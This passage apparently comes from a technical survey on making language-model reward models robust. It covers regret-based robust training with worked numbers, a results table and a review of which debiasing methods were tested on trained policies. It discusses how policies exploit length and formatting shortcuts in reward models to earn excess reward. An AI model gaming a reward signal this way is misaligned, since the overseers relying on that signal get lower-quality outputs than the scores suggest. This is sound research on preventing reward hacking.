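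A different reply accepts that the reward model will have errors and changes how the policy trains on it. Standard robust training maximizes the policy's value under the worst reward function within a distance δ of the learned one. Wang and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic and minimize regret instead, meaning the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy for the same reward function. For one prompt with learned scores *r*_i, the problem is

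minimize over π the maximum, over all *s* with Σ|*s*_i − *r*_i| ≤ δ, of max_i *s*_i − Σ π_i *s*_i

They show that there is always a worst case that raises only one response's score, by δ. This is the response with the highest *r*_i − δπ_i, which has a high score but little probability under the policy. The best policy can therefore give some probability to responses that score close to the top one. If three responses score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, the best policy always picks the first when δ is 0.1. At δ = 1 it splits 60% to 40% between the first two, and at δ = 4 the probabilities are about 42%, 37% and 22%.

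A real language model has too many possible responses to list, so Wang and colleagues estimate the solution from small groups of samples. This gives them a bonus, which they add to the reward in Group Relative Policy Optimization. They drop the usual KL penalty and instead use the policy's KL divergence from the starting model to increase δ during training, because the reward model's errors are likely to grow as the policy moves away from the starting model.

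| Training method | Highest gold reward reached |
|---|---|
| Regret-based robust training | 1.43 |
| Group Relative Policy Optimization | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Standard robust training | 0.79 |

The gold reward comes from a separate reward model that the policy does not train on. If the gold model also favors long or confident answers, it would not penalize a policy for exploiting that preference. The reported values are peaks, so a developer would need some other measure of quality to know when to stop optimizing.

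The method also seems poorly matched to shortcuts. A length bias consists of many small errors in the same direction, but the method treats these as no more plausible than one huge error. Under its distance measure, changing the scores of 100 long responses by 0.1 each counts as much as changing one response's score by 10. The hedging should limit how far the policy exploits any single overrated response, but if the responses that score nearly as high are all long, the policy will still spread its probability among long responses.

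### Which results come from trained policies

The evidence for the methods in earlier sections differs in how much optimization it involved.

Product-of-experts training, ODIN, RRM and the length term in DPO all have results from trained policies. The gains described earlier for patterning, SteerRM, PRISM and CROME were all measured on fixed pairs of responses.

Researchers have tested post-hoc calibration with both DPO-trained policies and best-of-N selection, and they have tested the reward models for questions about images with best-of-N selection. For reward models that score text, there are no published results of either kind for JTT, last-layer refitting, or group DRO with bias-aligned and bias-conflicting pairs.

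The large gains on RM-Bench Hard are therefore the least tested against optimization. Even after patterning, a policy could still earn excess reward if the reward model overrates some unusual combination of length and formatting that the benchmark lacks. Tie training is an intermediate case. It trains the policy directly, but in the hotel experiment the model only chose between two descriptions it was given, so it could not write a response that exploited any remaining shortcut.
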